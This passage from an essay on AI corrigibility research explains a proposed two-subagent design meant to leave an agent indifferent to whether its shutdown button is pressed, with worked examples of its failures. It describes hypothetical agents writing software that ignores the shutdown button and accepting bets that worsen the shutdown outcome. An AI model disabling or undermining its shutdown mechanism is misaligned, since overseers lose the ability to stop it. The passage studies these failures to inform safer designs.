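In 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed building a system from two subagents, one optimising for the world where somebody presses the shutdown button and the other for the world where nobody does. Each subagent takes the state of the button as given, so neither gains by making a press more or less likely.

The system's behavior depends on how the subagents reach a decision. Suppose it departs from a default plan only if neither subagent objects. One plan is worth 10 if nobody presses the button and 4 if somebody does, and another is worth 8 and 6. The subagents disagree about which is better, and they would still disagree if the 10 rose to 11, so the system has a preferential gap between the plans by the test of a slight improvement. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ would add the two values and could compare any such plans, so its preferences between the lotteries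 it actually faces are complete even though its preferences between worlds are not.

The subagent that optimises for the case in which the button is pressed gives the system a reason to keep shutdown safe. To save a little time, the compensated agent wrote software that ignored its button. This subagent would veto a switch to such software if the default were software that obeyed the button. But if the default were software that ignored the button, the other subagent would veto the repair because it would take a little extra time. Designers would therefore have to choose a safe default or let the subagents bargain.

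Bargaining is also risky because each subagent disregards losses in the other's world. Like the firm whose guarantor covered its losses, the system could accept a bet that wins a little money if nobody presses the button and loses a lot if somebody does. The subagent that optimises for the world where the button is pressed would veto this bet only if losing the money made the shutdown worse by its own standard.
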